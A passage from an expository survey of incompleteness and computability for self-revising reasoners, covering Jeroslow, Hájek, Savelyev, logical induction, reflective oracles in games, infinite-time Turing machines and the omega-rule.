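To see why, suppose such a theory T contained them all. T would then prove every true Sigma-2 sentence, because such a sentence is true only if some number satisfies a Pi-1 condition, and T would contain the Pi-1 sentence stating that this number satisfies it. With Rosser's method of comparing numbers, T could then decide every case of any Delta-2 property. One such property is being the code of a formula that T doesn't prove when its own code replaces the variable. Let D(x) be the formula with which T decides this property, and let d be its code. If T proves D(d), then d has the property, so T doesn't prove D(d). If T doesn't prove D(d), then d has the property, so T proves D(d). Both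 cases are contradictory.

Our complete theory therefore omits some true Pi-1 sentence and accepts its negation. This means that some program never halts, but the reasoner finally accepts that it halts. The reasoner also accepts that the program doesn't halt after one step, or two, or any other particular number. The theory is therefore omega-inconsistent, but it is still consistent, so a reasoner that retracts a sentence only when it finds a contradiction has no reason to retract the false one.

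The speculative reasoner's theory contains all true Pi-1 sentences, so Jeroslow's theorem implies that its theorems don't form a Delta-2 set. So although it avoids falsehoods, it must assert and retract some sentences infinitely often. The reasoner with the complete theory eventually settles on an answer for every sentence, but some of its answers are wrong.

In 1977, Petr Hájek extended Jeroslow's theorem by showing that any consistent theory that contains PA and has a Delta-n set of theorems, for n of at least 2, fails to prove some true Pi-(n − 1) sentence. He proved the same for theories with a Pi-n set of theorems if they are also n-consistent, meaning that they never prove a Sigma-n sentence of the form "some number has property B" while refuting B for each particular number. With n = 2, this second result covers Jeroslow's recurring sentences, provided that they are closed under deduction.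 Hájek also showed that these n-consistent theories are incomplete. Salehi and Seraji filled a small gap in his proof and showed that some Pi-(n − 1) sentence is undecided.

### What remains of Gödel's first theorem

The complete theory above shows that Rosser's version of the first incompleteness theorem does not hold for all definable theories. Salehi and Seraji show that it fails as soon as we go beyond theories with checkable axioms, because a consistent, complete theory can have a Pi-1 set of axioms.

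They also show that it is enough to assume instead that the theory proves no false Sigma-(n − 1) sentence. If such a theory contains Robinson's arithmetic and has a Sigma-n set of axioms, it leaves some Pi-n sentence undecided. For n = 1, this assumption amounts to consistency, which gives Rosser's theorem. For n = 2, a reasoner that asserts and retracts must leave some Pi-2 sentence undecided, unless it finally accepts a false Sigma-1 sentence. *On the depth of Gödel's incompleteness theorem* (2020) credits this generalisation to Makoto Kikuchi and Taishi Kurahashi as well.

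We can't weaken the assumption much further. If we start the step-by-step construction from arithmetic plus all true Pi-1 sentences, we get a complete theory that proves no false Sigma-1 sentence. Its definition is one level higher in the hierarchy, and the false sentences it proves are more complicated. The same construction works at every level.

### Which reasoners can certify themselves

A reasoner that changes its mind can prove its own consistency. Chao and Seraji (2016), in *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for Σ_n-definable theories*, construct an example by putting "PA is consistent" first in the list of sentences, and the reasoner accepts it. PA with this sentence added proves that the construction never produces a contradiction, so the complete theory proves its own consistency. Chao and Seraji note that Jeroslow had already given an example of such a theory.

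The claim of consistency is true, but the theory is wrong about its own theorems in other ways. Let G be the sentence that the theory proves equivalent to "G is not one of my theorems". Since the theory is complete, it proves either G or ¬G:

- If it proves G, it also proves that G isn't one of its theorems.
- If it proves ¬G, it also proves that G is one of its theorems. Since it proves its own consistency, it then proves that ¬G isn't one.

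In both cases, the theory proves some sentence and also proves that it doesn't prove that sentence. The philosopher G. E. Moore discussed a similarly odd statement, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Because the theory violates the derivability condition D1, the usual proof of Gödel's second theorem doesn't apply to it.

A stronger form of self-certification remains impossible. Chao and Seraji prove that if a theory contains PA, has a Sigma-(n + 1) set of axioms and proves no false Sigma-n sentence, then it can't prove that it proves no false Sigma-n sentence. For n = 0, this is Gödel's second theorem. For n = 1, it applies to reasoners that assert sentences and may later retract them.

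Suzuki and Yokoyama (2026), in *On some generalizations of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem*, give a short proof, which they credit to a referee. It considers false Pi-2 theorems instead of false Sigma-1 theorems. This makes no difference, because a false Pi-2 sentence "for every x, B(x)" has a false instance B(m), which is a Sigma-1 sentence. Suppose that T has a Sigma-2 set of axioms and no false Pi-2 theorems, and that T proves "T has no false Pi-2 theorems". We can then reason as follows:

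1. The proof uses only finitely many axioms of T. Let F contain these axioms, enough basic arithmetic from T, and a sentence for each of these axioms stating that it is an axiom of T. These added sentences are true and Sigma-2.
2. F is consistent. Otherwise T would prove that at least one of the added sentences is false, which would be a false Pi-2 theorem.
3. F has only finitely many axioms, so Gödel's ordinary second theorem applies, and F doesn't prove its own consistency.
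4. But F can prove that if F were inconsistent, T would prove that at least one of the added sentences is false. F also proves that T has no false Pi-2 theorems, so one of the added sentences really would be false. Since F contains them all, F proves that it is consistent, which contradicts step 3.

As with Feferman's description of PA's axioms, the result depends on how we describe the theory. Suppose T proves a false Pi-2 sentence B. We can describe its axioms as "the axioms of T, provided that B is false". Since B is false, this picks out exactly T's axioms. But T proves B, so it also proves that nothing fits the description. T can easily prove that a theory without axioms is consistent, so it proves its own consistency under this description. Suzuki and Yokoyama use this trick to show that if a theory cannot prove its own consistency under any Sigma-2 description, then it has no false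 Pi-2 theorems.

The ability to retract claims can also help a reasoner that never needs to retract any. *Peano's Smart Children* (Visser 1989) studies systems that have exactly the theorems of PA but include a procedure for correcting themselves. Because this procedure is part of their definition of a theorem, the systems can prove their own consistency.

### Savelyev's theorem and its precedents

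Savelyev proves that a reasoner that asserts and retracts sentences can't prove its own 1-consistency if it is 1-consistent and finally accepts PA. A 1-consistent reasoner never proves that some number has a checkable property while proving of each particular number that it lacks the property. In the proof, he first turns the reasoner into a speculative one by adding provisional Pi-1 sentences. He then shows that the new reasoner is consistent if the original is 1-consistent, and constructs a self-referential sentence directly from the machine's program.

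The case n = 1 of Chao and Seraji's paper, dated May 2016, already covers Savelyev's result, which he presents as the first extension of the second incompleteness theorem to theories that no program can list. He had also written in 2020 that he knew of no earlier work. His reasoner's theorems form a Sigma-2 set, and Salehi and Seraji note that for theories with basic arithmetic, 1-consistency is the same as proving no false Sigma-1 sentence. PA can prove the part of this equivalence that the comparison needs. The main device is also similar, since Chao and Seraji, like Savelyev, add all true Pi-1 sentences to the theory.

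Suzuki and Yokoyama credit the general theorem to Chao and Seraji and, independently, to Kikuchi and Kurahashi. According to Chao and Seraji, Jeroslow had proved a more restricted version for Delta-2 theories in 1975. Savelyev adds a construction that starts from machines that retract and doesn't use the diagonal lemma.

### Mathematics as humanity would finally settle it

Savelyev applies his theorems to human mathematics. He imagines a record of the arithmetical statements that humanity asserts and retracts over an infinite future, deciding by majority consensus what to assert. Let H be the set of statements that humanity eventually asserts and never retracts again.

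Gödel's disjunction is about what an idealised human mind could prove, and Savelyev objects that the idealisation can itself introduce noncomputability. Even if a computer could simulate everything people do, there might be no program that can list H, just as no program can list what the machine for polynomial equations finally accepts. So showing that no program can list H wouldn't show that people can do anything a machine can't.

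His version therefore compares H with machines that may also retract. If H includes PA, at least one of these holds:

- No machine that asserts and retracts has exactly H as its set of theorems.
- H isn't 1-consistent.
- Some true statement of arithmetic doesn't follow from H.

Savelyev also shows that H can't refute this true statement if H is 2-consistent. By Salehi and Seraji's theorem, 1-consistency already guarantees that some statement is undecided, though perhaps a different one. To connect the first alternative to physics, Savelyev assumes that some such machine produces H if all the relevant physical processes are computable.

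Savelyev finds it inconceivable that H isn't 1-consistent, because human knowledge seems to converge on the truth. The complete theory above gives a reason to be less confident. A community that retracted claims only when they led to contradictions could settle every arithmetical question, never meet another contradiction, and still be wrong for ever about whether some program halts. His confidence is justified only if mathematicians can correct such errors in some way besides looking for contradictions.

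### Putnam's argument about prediction

A reasoner can also hold beliefs to a degree and adjust them without first accepting a sentence and then rejecting it. In 1963, Putnam used a diagonal argument to criticise Rudolf Carnap's search for a general rule for how strongly evidence supports a prediction.

The simplest version of the argument starts with a program that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and, before each digit, outputs a probability that the digit will be 1. We can use the program to build a sequence that it predicts badly. If the probability is at least ½, the next digit is 0, and otherwise it is 1. The program never gives the actual next digit a probability above ½, however much of the sequence it has seen. But the sequence is computable, because we can run the program to find each digit. So no computable predictor learns every computable sequence.

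For example, if k of the first n digits are 1, Laplace's rule of succession gives (k + 1)/(n + 2) as the probability that the next digit is 1.

| Digits so far | Probability of 1 | Next digit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 |

The result is the alternating sequence 010101…, a pattern that a person would notice almost immediately. We could make the rule look for alternation, but the improved rule would have its own bad sequence.

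Putnam pointed out that a predictor can do better if scientists supply it with hypotheses. It uses one hypothesis until the data refute it, then moves on to the next. This method eventually learns any computable sequence for which somebody proposes the right rule. It doesn't contradict the diagonal argument, because no program can propose all the rules that produce infinite computable sequences without also proposing some that stop producing terms. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 predictor combines all programs, including those that stop producing terms, and learns every computable sequence, but a computer can only approximate its probabilities in the limit.

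### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, applies graded belief to mathematics. A reasoner assigns probabilities to sentences while a theorem prover gradually outputs the theorems of a theory such as PA. The probabilities should be reasonable even before a sentence has been proved or refuted.

The paper treats these probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence A pays 1 if A is true and 0 if A is false. Each day, programs called traders buy or sell shares based on the prices. A trader must compute its orders for day n in time polynomial in n, and the orders must depend continuously on the prices, so a tiny price change can't cause a jump in what the trader buys or sells.

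The truth of A may be unknown, so "Logical Induction" values a trader's shares under every assignment of truth values that propositional logic and the theorems published so far don't rule out. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit, so that it risks a limited loss for an unlimited possible gain. The reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no such trader exploits its prices.

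This requirement has many consequences. If the price of a theorem stayed at 0.7, a trader could wait for the prover to publish the theorem and then buy a share every day, making 0.3 each time. So the price of every theorem must approach 1. If a price kept moving from below 0.4 to above 0.6 and back, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high, making at least 0.2 per share each time. So every price must converge.

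The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, and sentences that PA doesn't decide have limits strictly between 0 and 1. The complete theory described earlier has to include either "PA is consistent" or its negation, but a logical inductor over PA never becomes certain of either. For any computable function f, though, its price on day n for the finite version "PA has no contradiction with at most f(n) symbols" approaches 1 as n grows.

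Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the criterion. It keeps adding traders with limited budgets, then looks for prices at which their combined orders can make at most a tiny profit, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, because the orders depend continuously on the prices.

Continuity also lets the reasoner handle self-reference. For each day n, let Cₙ be the sentence "the price of Cₙ on day n is below ½". If that price were well below ½, Cₙ would be true and traders would profit by buying it, and if it were well above ½, Cₙ would be false and they would profit by selling. The price of Cₙ on day n therefore approaches ½ as n grows. Lawvere's theorem explains how this differs from a yes-or-no predictor. Swapping "yes" and "no" has no fixed point, but replacing a probability p with 1 − p has one at ½. Reflective oracles avoid contradiction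 in a similar way by answering some questions at random.

Putnam's argument still applies, because each version of C is either true or false and its price on its own day is no useful guide to which. The prover eventually publishes the answer, and that version's price then moves towards 0 or 1. The traders can't exploit this earlier because they don't have enough time to work out the prices.

The reasoner also learns about its own current beliefs. If its price for some sentence is 0.72 on a late day, then on that same day it gives a probability close to 1 to the statement that this price lies between 0.7 and 0.75. The theorem covers any sequence of sentences that a program can produce efficiently, but it allows a margin of error that shrinks over time. If a price is very close to the edge of the range, the reasoner may remain unsure whether the price is inside the range. Without this exception,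 the sentence C would cause a contradiction.

The reasoner trusts its future beliefs in two ways. First, the probability it gives a sentence now is approximately the average of the probabilities it expects to give it later. For example, if it thinks that its later probability is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3, its current probability should be about 0.6. Second, if it assumes that its later probability will be above 0.8, it now gives the sentence a probability of at least about 0.8. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the reasoner only treats its later probabilities as better informed than its current ones and doesn't prove that whatever it will accept is true.

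All these results hold only in the limit. The theorems about introspection and self-trust guarantee that the errors approach zero, but they don't bound the errors on any given day. The paper proves that the criterion still holds if the prices on any finite number of days are replaced with arbitrary ones, so a logical inductor could have absurd prices for the first million days. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use, so its guarantees apply to an idealised reasoner that has as much time as it needs.

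## Machines with oracles or infinite running time

A machine that may revise its answers can eventually settle on the right answer about whether any given program halts, but it can't always tell when an answer is final. An oracle is an outside source that supplies the final answers at once.

### Turing's oracle machines

Turing introduced oracles in a short section of his 1939 paper on extending theories along the ordinals. An oracle machine runs an ordinary finite program with one extra instruction, which submits a question of some fixed kind and receives the correct answer in a single step. In *Logic and Computation*, Tanaka describes the oracle as an additional, infinitely long tape that already holds all the answers.

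The essay *Alan Turing* reports that Turing added only that the oracle "cannot be a machine". It mentions an interpretation that relates the oracle to the intuition that lets mathematicians see that a Gödel sentence is true. An oracle for the halting problem would be far more powerful than this intuition. Mathematicians accept a theory's Gödel sentence because they already trust the theory, but the oracle would reveal whether any theory with a checkable set of axioms is consistent. A machine with the oracle would write a program that searches for a contradiction in the theory and ask the oracle whether the program halts. The machine could settle Goldbach's conjecture, or any other Pi-1 sentence, in the same way, and could also decide which sentences PA proves.

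Even with the oracle, the machine cannot answer some questions. For example, to find out whether a program halts on every input, it can query the oracle about inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on. A single "no" shows that the program does not, but if every answer is "yes", the machine keeps querying forever.

A machine with a halting oracle can decide exactly the limit-computable sets, which are those where an ordinary program settles on the correct answer about membership after finitely many revisions. The oracle machine runs such a program and, after each answer, uses the oracle to check whether a search for a later revision would halt. If it wouldn't, the current answer is final. Conversely, a machine without an oracle can simulate the oracle machine by assuming that each program it would check runs for ever, and correcting its conclusions whenever one halts. It eventually reaches the same answer,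 but can't in general tell when that answer is final.

### The halting proof one level up

The halting oracle covers only ordinary programs, not programs that consult it. Suppose a program D uses the oracle and outputs "halts" or "runs for ever" for every program that uses the oracle. The recursion theorem still holds, because an instruction to consult the oracle is just another line of text. So there is a program C that obtains its own text, runs D on it and does the opposite of what D outputs. C can run D because both have the same oracle. D's output for C is therefore wrong.

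D can still be right about every ordinary program. An ordinary program can't act as D's contrarian, because it would need the oracle to run D.

A second oracle could answer halting questions about all programs that use the first. But programs that use the second oracle have their own halting problem, which they can't decide. The halting problem for programs that use an oracle is called the jump of that oracle. The ordinary halting problem is 0′, the halting problem for machines with an oracle for 0′ is 0″, and so on.

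Turing's oracle answered questions of the form "for every x, is there a y such that …?", a class one step above the halting problem that includes whether an ordinary machine prints infinitely many digits. He then adapted his 1936 argument to show that no machine with this oracle can decide the same question about all machines that use it. He was looking for a problem that his oracle couldn't solve, and *History of Degrees* notes that Post described the definition of oracle machines as a "side issue" in Turing's paper. Post was among the first to see how useful it would be to compare problems by whether an oracle for one would solve another.

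### Post's theorem

Post's theorem matches the sequence of jumps with the arithmetical hierarchy. A set is Sigma-(n + 1) exactly when some program with an oracle for the n-th jump can list it, and Delta-(n + 1) exactly when such a program can decide it.

| Oracle | Sets it can decide | Sets it can list | A question it can't decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | Delta-1 | Sigma-1 | Does program x halt on input 0? |
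| 0′ | Delta-2 | Sigma-2 | Does program x halt on every input? |
| 0″ | Delta-3 | Sigma-3 | Does program x halt on all but finitely many inputs? |
| n-th jump | Delta-(n + 1) | Sigma-(n + 1) | Does program x, using this oracle, halt on input 0? |

The case n = 1 shows how the proof works. Suppose x is in a set exactly when there is a y such that R(x, y, z) holds for all z, where a program can check R. For each y, a machine with the halting oracle can determine whether a search for a counterexample z ever halts. It tries y = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and lists x once it finds a y for which the search never halts.

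Conversely, suppose that a machine with the halting oracle lists x. By then it has asked only finitely many questions, so a finite record can describe the run up to that point. For each program it asked about that halts, the record can include the number of steps the program takes. For each one that runs for ever, the record is correct if the program hasn't stopped after t steps, for every t. So x is in the set exactly when there is a record that passes a mechanical check for every t, which is a Sigma-2 definition.

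A reasoner with an oracle for any of these jumps therefore has a theoremhood predicate in the language of arithmetic. By the four-way theorem, it can't be both sound and complete if it accepts statements in that language. An oracle that combined all the finite jumps would settle every arithmetical sentence, but machines using it still couldn't decide their own halting problem.

### Two players who know each other's code

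In this hierarchy, each machine can predict the machines on lower levels but not all the machines on its own level. Two machines on the same level may therefore be unable to predict each other. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, illustrate this with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ.

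Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. If each runs the other to find out what it will do, neither run ever ends. Even without this regress, the players couldn't each predict the other correctly and also act in their own interest. If the first player were certain to choose heads, the second would choose tails, and the first would then have done better with tails.

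Two players who both have a halting oracle still can't use it to predict each other, because the oracle can't predict programs that use it. Giving one player an oracle for the next Turing jump would let that player predict the other, but the other still couldn't predict it. Classical game theory avoids the problem by letting players choose at random. Fallenstein et al. wanted players to be ordinary programs within the world they reason about, so they put the randomness into the oracle.

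### Reflective oracles

A question to a reflective oracle consists of a program M and a fraction p. M may flip coins and may consult the same oracle. For programs that are certain to halt with output 0 or 1, the rules are:

- If M's chance of outputting 1 is greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If the chance is less than p, the oracle answers 0.
- If the chance is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

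Each answer is independent of earlier ones, even when a question is repeated. The contrarian program C now queries the oracle on whether C's own probability of outputting 1 is above ½, and outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, then C outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

| q | C's chance of outputting 1 | Value of q that the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
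| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | any value |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only q = 0.5 is consistent with the rules. The oracle must answer C's question by a fair coin flip, so C outputs 0 and 1 with equal probability. Other questions can require uneven odds. If C instead asks whether its chance is above 0.8, the only consistent value is q = 0.2, which makes C's chance exactly 0.8.

We can prove that consistent odds always exist for one program that asks only one question about itself. Let f(q) be the program's chance of outputting 1 when the oracle answers 1 with chance q. If f(1) is at least p, the oracle can always answer 1. If f(0) is at most p, it can always answer 0. Otherwise, f(0) is above p and f(1) is below p. Since f is continuous, f(q) = p for some q between 0 and 1, and the oracle can answer 1 with that chance. The contrarian falls into this third case.

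The odds for all possible questions depend on one another, so the general proof must find them all together. Fallenstein and co-authors start from any assignment of odds to questions, work out how the programs would behave, and then determine which odds the rules permit. If M's chance differs from p, the rules permit only one value, and if it equals p, they permit every value from 0 to 1. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, in a version that Ky Fan proved for infinitely many dimensions, guarantees that at least one assignment is among those the rules permit when the process starts from it. The theorem requires the permitted values to form an unbroken range. If the oracle had to answer 0 or 1 with certainty in a tie, the contrarian would have no solution.

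For some finite collections of questions, one can find suitable odds by solving a game. Fallenstein and colleagues consider n questions about programs that each call the oracle at most B times, and only on questions from the same collection. They construct a game with n(2B + 1) players, each with two options, whose equilibria give the oracle's odds. For ten questions and at most three calls per program, the game has 70 players.

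### What a reflective oracle leaves out

A program can use a reflective oracle to estimate its own chance of outputting 1 as precisely as it likes. It asks the oracle whether the chance is above ½, then above ¼ or ¾ depending on the answer, and so on. But it can't find out for certain whether the chance is exactly ½. Otherwise it could output 1 when the chance was at most ½ and 0 when it was greater, and both cases would be contradictory.

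The oracle also gives only probabilities. The contrarian can use it to learn that it is about equally likely to output 0 or 1, but not to learn what it will output on the next run, because that depends on a separate random answer from the oracle.

Sometimes the rules don't determine the odds. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program's own chance q of outputting 1 is above ½, then outputs the answer. The rules allow q = 0, q = ½ and q = 1, so three oracles can give different answers about the program, each correct when the program uses that oracle. Henkin's sentence, which is equivalent to its own provability, is similar, but Löb's theorem shows that it is provable.

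Reflective oracles don't generally reveal whether a program halts either. Fallenstein and co-authors extend the rules to programs that may run forever. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle may answer as if the program's probability of outputting 1 were any number from 0.3 to 0.5. For a program that never outputs anything, it may use any number from 0 to 1.

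### Agents that model one another

An agent can use a reflective oracle to choose between two actions without simulating the other agents. Let u(0) and u(1) be the expected values of actions 0 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent considers a program E that outputs 1 with chance

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2.

This chance is above ½ exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether the chance is above ½, then takes action 1 if the answer is 1 and action 0 if the answer is 0. For example, if action 0 is worth 0.8 and action 1 is worth 0.6, E's chance is 0.4, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes action 0. The agent calls the oracle only once, so it always reaches a decision, and other agents can safely include it in their models of the world.

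In Matching Pennies, let a be the first player's chance of choosing heads and b the second player's. With heads as action 1, the formula gives b for the first player and 1 − a for the second. If b were above ½, the oracle would make the first player always choose heads. The second player would then always choose tails, so b would be 0, a contradiction. Assuming b is below ½ leads to a similar contradiction, so b must be ½. A similar argument shows that a is also ½.

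These odds form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. Fallenstein and co-authors prove that agents of this kind always play one, and that every equilibrium of such a game comes from some reflective oracle. If two drivers have to choose a side of the road, one oracle will make both keep left and another will make both keep right. Part of the coordination therefore comes from the shared oracle rather than the players' own reasoning.

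### Learning what the others will do

The players described so far have each other's programs. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players in a repeated game who instead have to learn how the others behave. They proved that the players will eventually play almost as they would in an equilibrium if each starts by giving some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to what the others will actually do.

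It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best strategies for players who are unsure which of its members they face. The class of computable strategies doesn't work because, by Putnam's argument, a player who can learn to predict every computable strategy is not computable.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses the class of all strategies that programs can compute with a given reflective oracle. A program with this oracle can combine predictions from every strategy in the class, because the oracle fills in the missing probabilities for programs that don't halt. It can also find a best response to the combined prediction, so both the prediction and the response belong to the class.

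A strategy in this class can even be designed to contradict all the others. At step t, it queries the oracle about what the t-th program is more likely to do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic program therefore differs from this strategy at some step. But the strategy is itself the k-th program for some k, so at step k it queries the oracle about itself. It then acts at random, whereas Turing's machine H got stuck when it reached its own number. The class is therefore not subject to a theorem of John Nachbar's, which rules out certain rich classes of strategies if each random strategy in them has a suitable deterministic counterpart.

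Wyeth and colleagues also prove a result about players who don't know the game and may not even know that other players exist. A player who only maximises expected reward may avoid experiments that look dangerous and so never learn what they would reveal. These players therefore use Thompson sampling. They pick a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, act as if it were true for a while, and then pick again. In any computable game, the chance that each player's strategy is within any chosen margin of the best response approaches 1 over time.

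A program can do all of this by approximation, since some reflective oracles are limit-computable. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved this in 2016 for programs with two possible outputs, and Wyeth and colleagues extend the proof to any finite number of outputs. The program's approximations to the strategies keep improving, but it can't tell how close they are at any given time. As with logical induction, the results are about what happens in the limit, and the method isn't a practical way to play games.

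A machine with a halting oracle can compute the answer probabilities of a limit-computable reflective oracle to any precision. The reflective oracle is therefore no stronger than the halting oracle in this respect, but it can forecast the machines that use it, which the halting oracle can't do for its own users. Other reflective oracles aren't limit-computable, and their answers about programs that never halt can encode any infinite sequence.

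The most questionable assumption is that all the players share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify when the players are separate people. They consider it more reasonable for a single agent that predicts itself, such as Self-AIXI, a theoretical agent that Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. Self-AIXI predicts its future actions instead of planning them, and uses those predictions to choose its next action. Catt and colleagues' argument that it would learn to act optimally assumes that its own strategy is among those it considers possible. Reflective oracles provide a class of strategies for which this is true, although Wyeth and colleagues leave another of the argument's conditions unproved.

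### Turing machines that run past infinity

A machine can also gain power by running for longer. *Infinite Time Turing Machines* (Hamkins and Lewis, 2000) keeps Turing's finite programs and infinite tape but lets the computation continue after infinitely many steps. Jeffrey Kidder defined these machines in 1989, and he and Hamkins worked out the early theory as graduate students at Berkeley. Physicists have described possible spacetimes in which one observer could receive the result of another's endless computation after a finite time, but Hamkins and Lewis study only what the machines could compute.

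The stages of a computation are ordinals, so stage ω follows all the finite stages. An ordinary instruction determines each next stage from the one before, but a limit stage such as ω has no stage immediately before it. The machine then follows three special rules:

- The head returns to the first cell of the tape.
- The machine enters a special "limit" state, so its program can tell that a limit has occurred.
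- Each cell that eventually stopped changing keeps its final value, and each cell that changed infinitely often gets the value 1.

These rules make the ordinary halting problem easy. The machine simulates the given program and outputs "halts" if the program stops. If the machine reaches the limit state, the program has run for infinitely many steps without stopping, so the machine outputs "runs for ever".

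The machine can also find out whether an ordinary program prints infinitely many digits, which was Turing's original question. It keeps one cell at 0 as a flag and changes it to 1 and back to 0 each time the program prints a digit. At stage ω, the flag is 1 if the program printed infinitely many digits and 0 otherwise.

### How they decide every arithmetical question

The machine can decide whether a sentence of the form "there is a y such that, for all z, R(y, z)" is true. It reserves one cell, initially 0, for each y. During the first ω steps, it checks every pair of numbers and writes a 1 in cell y if it finds a z for which R(y, z) fails. At stage ω, cell y still contains 0 exactly when R(y, z) holds for all z. The machine then searches these cells for a 0. The sentence is true if it finds one and false if it reaches the next limit stage without finding one.

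Each extra quantifier requires at most one more limit. Hamkins and Lewis prove that the sets a machine can decide within some fixed finite number of limits are exactly those definable in arithmetic. No fixed number of limits is enough for all arithmetical sentences, but each sentence has only finitely many quantifiers, so a single program can decide any arithmetical sentence before stage ω².

With more time, the machines can answer questions beyond arithmetic, such as whether an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s codes a well-order. The machine looks for the smallest element of the order, keeping its best guess on the tape and flashing a flag whenever the guess changes. If the guess changes infinitely often, there is no smallest element and the order is not a well-order. Otherwise, the machine erases the smallest element and repeats the search on the rest. If it eventually erases everything,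 the order is a well-order. A similar method lets it recognise every correct name in Kleene's system, which a reasoner would need to do to reach all arithmetical truths by repeated reflection.

### Their own halting problem

The recursion theorem holds for infinite-time machines, with the same proof. The proof requires only that a program can put one finite text into another and run the result, however long that takes. It follows that no infinite-time program can decide, for each infinite-time program, whether it halts. If such a program D existed, a contrarian program could obtain its own text, run D on it, then halt if D's output was "no" and run forever if it was "yes". D might take more than ω² steps, but it would have to finish at some stage, and the contrarian could then continue.

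An infinite-time machine can solve the ordinary halting problem by waiting until stage ω, by which time every ordinary program that will ever halt has done so. To use the same method on infinite-time programs, it would have to wait until every such program that ever halts on a blank tape has done so. No program that starts on a blank tape can detect when this has happened. If one could, it could halt at that point, and it would then be a halting program that finished after every halting program had finished, which is a contradiction.

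For each deadline before that moment, some program can still decide which programs halt on a blank tape before the deadline.

Hamkins and Lewis also show that every infinite-time computation either halts or enters a permanent loop by some countable stage, meaning a stage with only countably many stages before it. A computation can repeat a configuration without being in a permanent loop. For example, a program might switch a cell between 0 and 1, repeating the same configurations many times before stage ω, then enter the limit state at stage ω and halt.

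The four-way theorem still applies to an infinite-time reasoner that uses a rich enough language. Hamkins and Lewis show that every set whose members an infinite-time machine can confirm is definable by a formula that quantifies over both numbers and sets of numbers. A reasoner that accepts statements in this language can therefore express its own theoremhood predicate in it, so if the reasoner is sound, it leaves some of these statements undecided.

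### The lost melody

An ordinary machine that can recognise a particular finite string can also produce it, by trying every string until it finds the right one. Hamkins and Lewis prove that, for infinite-time machines, there is an infinite sequence c of 0s and 1s such that one program can decide whether any given sequence is c, but no program that starts on a blank tape can write c as its output. They compare c to a forgotten melody that you can't sing but can recognise when someone else sings it.

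The sequence c codes an ordinal large enough that every program started on a blank tape has either halted or entered a permanent loop within that many steps. Many sequences code such ordinals, so Hamkins and Lewis select one using Gödel's constructible hierarchy, which builds sets in stages and puts them in a definite order. They take the smallest such ordinal that the hierarchy shows to be countable at the next stage, and let c be the first sequence in the order that codes it.

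If a machine could write c, it could simulate any program along this timetable and see whether the program halts or loops. It could then decide which programs halt on a blank tape, which is impossible.

To recognise c, the machine carries out these checks on a given sequence:

1. It checks that the sequence codes a well-order, using the method described above.
2. It simulates every program along that order and checks that each one halts or enters a permanent loop before the end.
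3. It constructs the hierarchy along the same order and checks that the ordinal is the smallest suitable one and that the sequence is the first to code it.

Only c passes all three checks. The machine can't find c by trying every possible sequence, because there are uncountably many.

If someone gives the machine the sequence c, the machine can check that c is genuine and then use it to predict every program that starts on a blank tape, including programs that contain the machine's own text. An ordinary machine can't check an alleged halting oracle this way, because it can't confirm every correct answer that a program runs for ever. Later work, including *The Lost Melody Phenomenon* (2014), examines sequences that other kinds of infinite-time machine can recognise but not write.

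Having c doesn't solve the halting problem for programs that receive c as their input. For ordinary machines, halting on a blank tape and halting on a given input are equally hard to decide, since one can always write a finite input into the program. An infinite-time machine can receive an infinite input, which may not fit into any finite program. A contrarian that also receives c can use c to run any proposed predictor and then do the opposite of what it predicts.

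## Provers with infinite proofs, and the theory of all arithmetical truths

An infinite-time machine can settle a claim about all numbers by checking every case and then acting on the results. The omega-rule similarly lets a prover infer "for every x, A(x)" once it has proved A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on. Ordinary proofs are finite, so they cannot include a step with infinitely many premises.

PA often proves every case of a general claim without proving the claim itself. Its own consistency is one example, and a single use of the omega-rule turns PA's proofs of the separate cases into a proof that PA is consistent. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Omega-completeness* entry notes that Gödel's first theorem established such a gap. PA proves each case of the Gödel sentence but not the sentence itself.

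Tarski (1939), in *On undecidable statements in enlarged systems of logic and the concept of truth*, recalls that he drew attention to the rule in 1926 and discussed it in a lecture in Warsaw in 1927. Hilbert published a version in 1931, and Carnap used the rule a few years later to define which sentences are analytic. Rosser (1937), in *Gödel Theorems for Non-Constructive Logics*, calls it Carnap's rule and remarks that Hilbert "did practically nothing" with it. The *Carnap rule* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics still says that Carnap was the first to consider it, but Tarski's dates contradict this.

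### How the rule proves every arithmetical truth

*The Completeness of PA with the ω-rule*, a 2011 blog post, gives the standard proof that PA with the unrestricted omega-rule proves exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. Everything this system proves is true, because its axioms are true and its rules preserve truth. The omega-rule preserves truth because 0, 1, 2 and so on are all the natural numbers.

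To see that the prover misses nothing, *The Completeness of PA with the ω-rule* (2011) shows that it proves or refutes every sentence, starting with the simplest:

- Calculation proves or refutes any equation between particular numbers, such as 2 + 3 = 5.
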